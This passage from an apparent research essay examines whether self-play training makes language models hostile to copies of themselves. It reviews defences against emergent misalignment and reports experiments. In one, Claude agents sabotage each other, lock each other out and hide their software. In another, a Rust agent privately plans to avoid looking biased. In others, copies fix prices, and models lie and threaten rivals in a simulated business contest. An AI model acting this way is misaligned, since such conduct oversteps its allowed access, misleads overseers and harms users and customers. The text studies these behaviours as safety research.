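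A self-play version might add games or negotiations in which the model treats the other player fairly, under many different prompts. Some of the prompts should mention opponents and scores, so that the model doesn't associate those words only with beating someone. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that bad examples misplaced among the clean ones did much more harm than clean examples misplaced under the inoculation prompt. A developer who is unsure whether a negotiation was fair should therefore leave it out of the clean set.

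The model still showed the habit when prompted to. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tried to prevent this by replacing the English instruction in training with an invented word that users can't type. Typing the English instruction made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned after training with Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method, but at most 8% after training with the invented word. The invented-word method failed on flattery and harassment, and it hides the behaviour instead of removing it. It would also be hard to apply to games, because a game prompt has to explain the rules in ordinary words, which could become cues.

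Riché and colleagues replaced the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They trained the adapter to produce the bad trait, kept it attached and unchanged during the rest of training, and then removed it. In nine experiments, adapters balanced keeping good traits and suppressing bad ones better than prompts did, although the margin was uncertain. The simplest version also created far fewer unexpected triggers. A developer could train such an adapter to produce spite and attach it during self-play, but it would influence every move, so the model would learn from games between two spiteful players.

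### Other defences and what they cost

Developers can also protect a model without telling it anything about the task. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods for doing this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. It also tested most of these methods on a smaller Qwen model learning mathematics by reinforcement learning. The first column below averages the results for the four bad datasets.

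| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Correct answers in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Steering toward an "evil" persona during training | 0.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 91.0% |
| Adding 5% ordinary data, chosen at random | 2.2% | 91.3% |
| Adding 5% ordinary data, chosen to counter misalignment | 1.0% | Not tested |

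The smaller model scored 66.3% in mathematics before training, so training with steering left it worse than no training. Steering adds the persona's vector to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards, on the same principle as inoculation. This worked well for imitation. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce its own answers while the vector is active, which could explain the damage and is a reason for caution about attaching a spiteful adapter during self-play.

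The penalty for moving away from the original model has a more exact effect. In reinforcement learning, the developer maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the original policy $\pi_0$, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If each response $y$ in a situation $s$ has an average score $R(y)$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid s) \propto \pi_0(y \mid s)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

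Two responses with the same average score therefore keep the original ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the original model makes one hostile remark about its opponent for every 99 neutral ones, and the remarks don't affect who wins. The ratio stays at 1 to 99, and chance can't gradually make hostile remarks more common. If the hostile responses score 0.1 higher on average and $\beta$ is 0.1, the ratio is multiplied by $e$ and becomes about 2.7 to 99.

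This calculation covers only the situations where the developer applies the penalty, so a penalty on game positions doesn't directly limit changes in how the model negotiates a contract. Riché and colleagues applied theirs to unrelated, neutral data instead, and it gave the worst overall balance of the methods they compared. Kaczér and colleagues found that the penalty can also stop a model from learning anything very different from what it already does. In one test, the model had to learn algebra in which the symbols for arithmetic operations had swapped meanings. It got at most 1% of the answers right with the penalty, compared with 30% to 38% without it. They also cite evidence that misalignment can return after a little more training without the penalty.

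Adding ordinary data has fewer drawbacks. Kaczér and colleagues selected examples to which an aligned model assigned high probability and misaligned models assigned low probability. They consider this the best defence overall, because the model also kept its ability to learn new tasks. But it is a form of data mixing, and Dubiński and colleagues point out that ordinary tests can miss misalignment after mixing. For self-play, it would be safer to mix in examples of fair dealing in competitive situations as well as everyday conversation.

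These comparisons used bad advice, code and mathematics, not games against a copy. Some of the same methods are already used in self-play, but for other reasons. Every system uses a game prompt, though the studies described earlier didn't test whether its wording affects how the model later treats rivals. Liu and colleagues turned off the penalty for moving away from the original model. The attacker-and-defender system Self-RedTeam mixed ordinary conversation into its training but wasn't tested for spite. Steering, adapters and invented words would all be new to this kind of training, and steering looks the least promising because of its effect on mathematics.

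## How copies of one model treat each other when their goals conflict

Copies of a model can also come into conflict after training, for example when several work on the same software for users who want different things. These conflicts help test the argument from shared weights, because every agent involved is the same model.

### Three copies and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment that deliberately created such a conflict. In each run, three copies of one Claude model had to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). The copies worked as agents, able to run commands and change files by themselves, and at first they didn't know about each other. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times per model and watched each run for four hours.

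Every model tested turned to sabotage. The agents quickly assumed that others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out and disguised their own software so that the others wouldn't remove it.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one gave up. A truce required all three agents to agree. Some runs were still unsettled after four hours.

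According to the software blog hyrax.dev, Sonnet 4.6 ended 61% of its runs by force and Opus 4.6 ended 60%. Dozens of their other runs never reached a settlement. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos models settled most of their runs within two hours. Mythos 5, the most capable of them, reached a truce in 98% of its runs.

That figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. Anthropic counted a run as a truce even if one agent had locked the others out and later reversed this, and it notes that Mythos models often locked others out before making peace. It concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can resort to force sooner.

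A truce could also leave users worse off. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the program's performance in each language and keep the best version. The Rust agent expected to win, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to look as if it was picking measures that favoured Rust. The other two accepted the result and gave up their own assignments. As *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out, two of the three users then didn't get what they had asked for.

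### Did the agents know they were fighting copies?

Anthropic doesn't report whether the agents realized that the others were copies of the same model. One Mythos Preview agent hesitated to lock the others out because this might harm "real colleagues", so it may have thought they were people.

The experiment therefore shows that copies will fight when their tasks clash, but not whether they would fight less if they recognised each other. Sharing weights gave them little reason to hold back anyway, because an agent lost nothing by destroying a copy's work.

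### Why the agents might have fought

The simplest explanation is that the agents' instructions conflicted. Only one version of the program could run on the shared machine, so an agent that did exactly as its user asked had to undo the others' work.

Suppose that getting its own language adopted is worth 1 to an agent, and failing is worth 0. Suppose also that it puts a weight $w$ on each of the other agents' results. If it locks the others out, it gets 1. A fair contest gives each agent a one-in-three chance, which is worth

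$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2w}{3}$$

This is less than 1 whenever $w$ is below 1. As in a zero-sum game, an agent that cared only about these results would use force if it could, whether it was kind, selfish or spiteful. The lockouts therefore don't show how much weight the agents gave to their rivals' success.

An agent with no chance of winning would be more informative. It would get $w$ if it let another agent succeed and 0 if it kept blocking everyone, so it would keep blocking only if $w$ were negative. The unsettled runs look a little like this case, but the agents in them may still have expected to win.

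In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson attributes the conflict to overeagerness. He expects that as developers train agents harder to complete their tasks, even small mistakes in instructions could set off surprising conflicts. On this reading, the conflict came from agents pushing too hard to finish their tasks, which doesn't require hostility toward whoever was in the way.

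Another explanation is that the agents misunderstood each other. At the start, each agent was only following orders that happened to undo the others' work. An agent that mistakes this for an attack may fight back. After that, its belief is partly true, because the others really are sabotaging it.

Many of the runs ended in a way that fits this explanation. Some agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. These agents often apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly. An agent that wanted its rivals to lose for its own satisfaction would have had no reason to let them back in after winning. But the researchers didn't control which agents found out about the conflicting instructions, so they can't tell whether the discovery itself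 ended the fighting. A model that is better at understanding others may also be more willing to compromise.

This experiment can't isolate the effect of a trained disposition to harm rivals, the explanation that matters most for self-play. That disposition would be evident only if an agent harmed a rival with nothing to gain, and in the migration task, stopping the others could always help an agent finish its own work. Every run also included both the conflicting instructions and the mistaken belief. To separate these, the researchers could have told some agents at the start that the others were honestly following different orders. They could also have given some agents the chance to harm a copy whose work didn't affect theirs.

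Even a clear excess of hostility would not suggest that self-play caused it, because little is public about how Anthropic trains its models to deal with other agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes the model's later training in general terms, as making it an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in the company's published constitution. Anderson writes that public information about leading developers shows only subagent training, in which an agent learns to do work that another agent assigns. Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 also differ in far more than their experience of other agents, so the gap between them can't be attributed to any one part of their training.

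*The Agents Called a Truce* gives further reasons to interpret the percentages cautiously. The researchers assigned the contradictory tasks themselves and gave the agents administrator access, two conditions that rarely occur together in normal use. They also tested only Claude models. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment, but the results can't show how often such conflicts happen.

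### Copies that fix prices and defect together

The same Anthropic report includes a game in which copies cooperated when they should have competed. Between three and eight agents sold identical goods, which they all bought at a wholesale price of 10, and each was told to maximise its own profit. Buyers in this kind of game go to the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down toward 10 and leave almost no profit.

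When the agents could send each other private messages, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent explained in the first round that a price war would only reduce everyone's profit. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still colluded, this time by matching each other's publicly listed prices to the penny.

This is some evidence against strong spite. Suppose $n$ sellers share a total profit of $\Pi$ equally, and each again puts a weight $w$ on every other seller's profit. Colluding is then worth

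$$\frac{\Pi}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)w\bigr)$$

to each seller, while a price war that wipes out all profit is worth 0. A seller would prefer the price war only if $w$ were below $-1/(n-1)$, which is −1/2 with three sellers and −1/7 with eight. The collusion doesn't show that the copies were kind to each other either. A selfish seller will keep its price high if it expects that undercutting the others would start a price war, and customers pay for the arrangement.

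In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, however, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their scores. Selfish players would also defect, but Anthropic presents the result as an example of conformity, not hostility. Copies with similar instructions tend to make the same choices, good or bad. When 30 agents started work on a game together, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name.

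Conformity can also cause harm that nobody intends. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs, and they had no other way to coordinate. Each agent was only trying to get its own jobs through, but it flooded the system with requests and made things worse for the others. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

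The same tendency might explain why conflicts between copies end so differently from one model to another. If three people each had an independent 50% chance of backing down, all three would back down one time in eight. Three copies that always made the same choice would all back down half the time and all keep fighting the other half. A small change in how a model interprets the situation could therefore switch most of its conflicts from fighting to truce, or the reverse, without much change in how it values the others' success.

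### Antisocial answers without any training

Playing a competitive game can change how a model describes itself even if its weights stay the same. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had language models play three-player versions of the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. Each game lasted five rounds, and the players could exchange messages before every decision. Before and after each game, the researchers asked the models yes-or-no questions about their traits, such as whether they agreed that the end justifies the means.

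In the simplest condition, all three players were copies of the same model with the same prompt, which described each one as "a competitive game player". The table shows how much some of the scores changed in that condition, in percentage points.

| Model | The end justifies the means | Psychopathy | Agreeableness | Wish to cooperate with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +19 | +9 | −9 | +8 |
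| Llama-3.3-70B | +10 | +17 | −17 | −8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −3 | No clear change | No clear change | +7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −7 | No clear change | +4 | +7 |

Chang and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to drift toward antisocial behaviour after these games fits only DeepSeek and Llama well. Qwen became less antisocial on three of the four antisocial traits, and gpt-oss mostly became more cooperative. Three of the four models, including DeepSeek, expressed more interest in working with their own copies, even though DeepSeek's other answers had become considerably more ruthless. A model can therefore give more antisocial answers overall without becoming hostile to its copies.

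Llama's antisocial scores rose by about 25 points more, on average, when one of the other players was told to win by any means and another was told to value cooperation than when all three players had the same prompt.

In these mixed games, Llama's psychopathy score rose by 46 points when Chang and colleagues repeated its original prompt before each of its turns, and by 35 when they didn't. They argue that the prompt leaves out much of a model's character, including its agreeableness. The repeated description of the model as competitive may also matter. When the researchers added statements that the model had agreed with before the game, such as one about treating people with kindness, the psychopathy score hardly changed.

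None of this involved training. A language model rereads the earlier conversation each time it answers, so a record of threats and broken promises can influence its next answer much as an instruction would. According to the persona account, the model may infer from the record that it is playing a ruthless character. This could also have happened in Anthropic's experiment, where the agents' working records filled with accounts of sabotage as the conflict went on.

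Any test of self-play has to control for this effect. Suppose a model that has never been through self-play chooses to hurt a rival, even though doing so also hurts itself, 4% of the time in a new conversation and 14% of the time straight after a game. If a self-play model also does so 14% of the time straight after a game, self-play may have had no effect. An experimenter should test both models in new conversations, and then again after showing both the same record of a game. A difference in the new conversations would suggest that self-play changed the model's general disposition, while a difference only after the game record would suggest the conditional hostility described in the previous section.

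The trait scores are weak evidence about spite, because they are self-reports and none of the questions required the model to give anything up. The sample instructions also declared the player with the highest score the winner, which gives even a merely selfish player a reason to lower the others' scores. The researchers compared the answers only with those from before the game, so a long conversation about something else might have produced part of the same change.

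### Habits learned from training with other agents

There is also some evidence that training can change how models treat fellow agents outside the training tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some of the company's agents collaborated without being asked, and that this probably began as generalisation from multi-agent training.

If OpenAI is right, its agents learned to work with others in settings meant for collaboration and then did so when they should have worked alone. Training had presumably rewarded this cooperation. Training in which the other agent is always an opponent might also carry over to other settings, making a model quicker to treat other agents as obstacles.

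That inference is plausible but uncertain. OpenAI says it believes the explanation, but it offers no experiment comparing models with and without the multi-agent training. Agents might also seek out collaboration because it helps them succeed at many tasks, whereas spite by definition does not. A model could learn from self-play to expect opposition without coming to value an opponent's loss.

Anderson describes a case closer to competition. After Anthropic introduced training meant to make Claude resist hostile agents, the model began to lie, form illegal cartels and threaten rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business contest. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training combined with training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8. Removing the training gives better evidence than comparing unrelated models, but because Anthropic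 removed both parts at once, the result doesn't show which one mattered. The model could also have lied and threatened rivals to increase its profits, so its behaviour was ruthless but not necessarily spiteful.

Opus 4.8 sabotaged its copies in the migration experiment even without the training that earlier models had received. That training may have affected the earlier models, but a model can start a conflict without it when its instructions clash with those of its copies.
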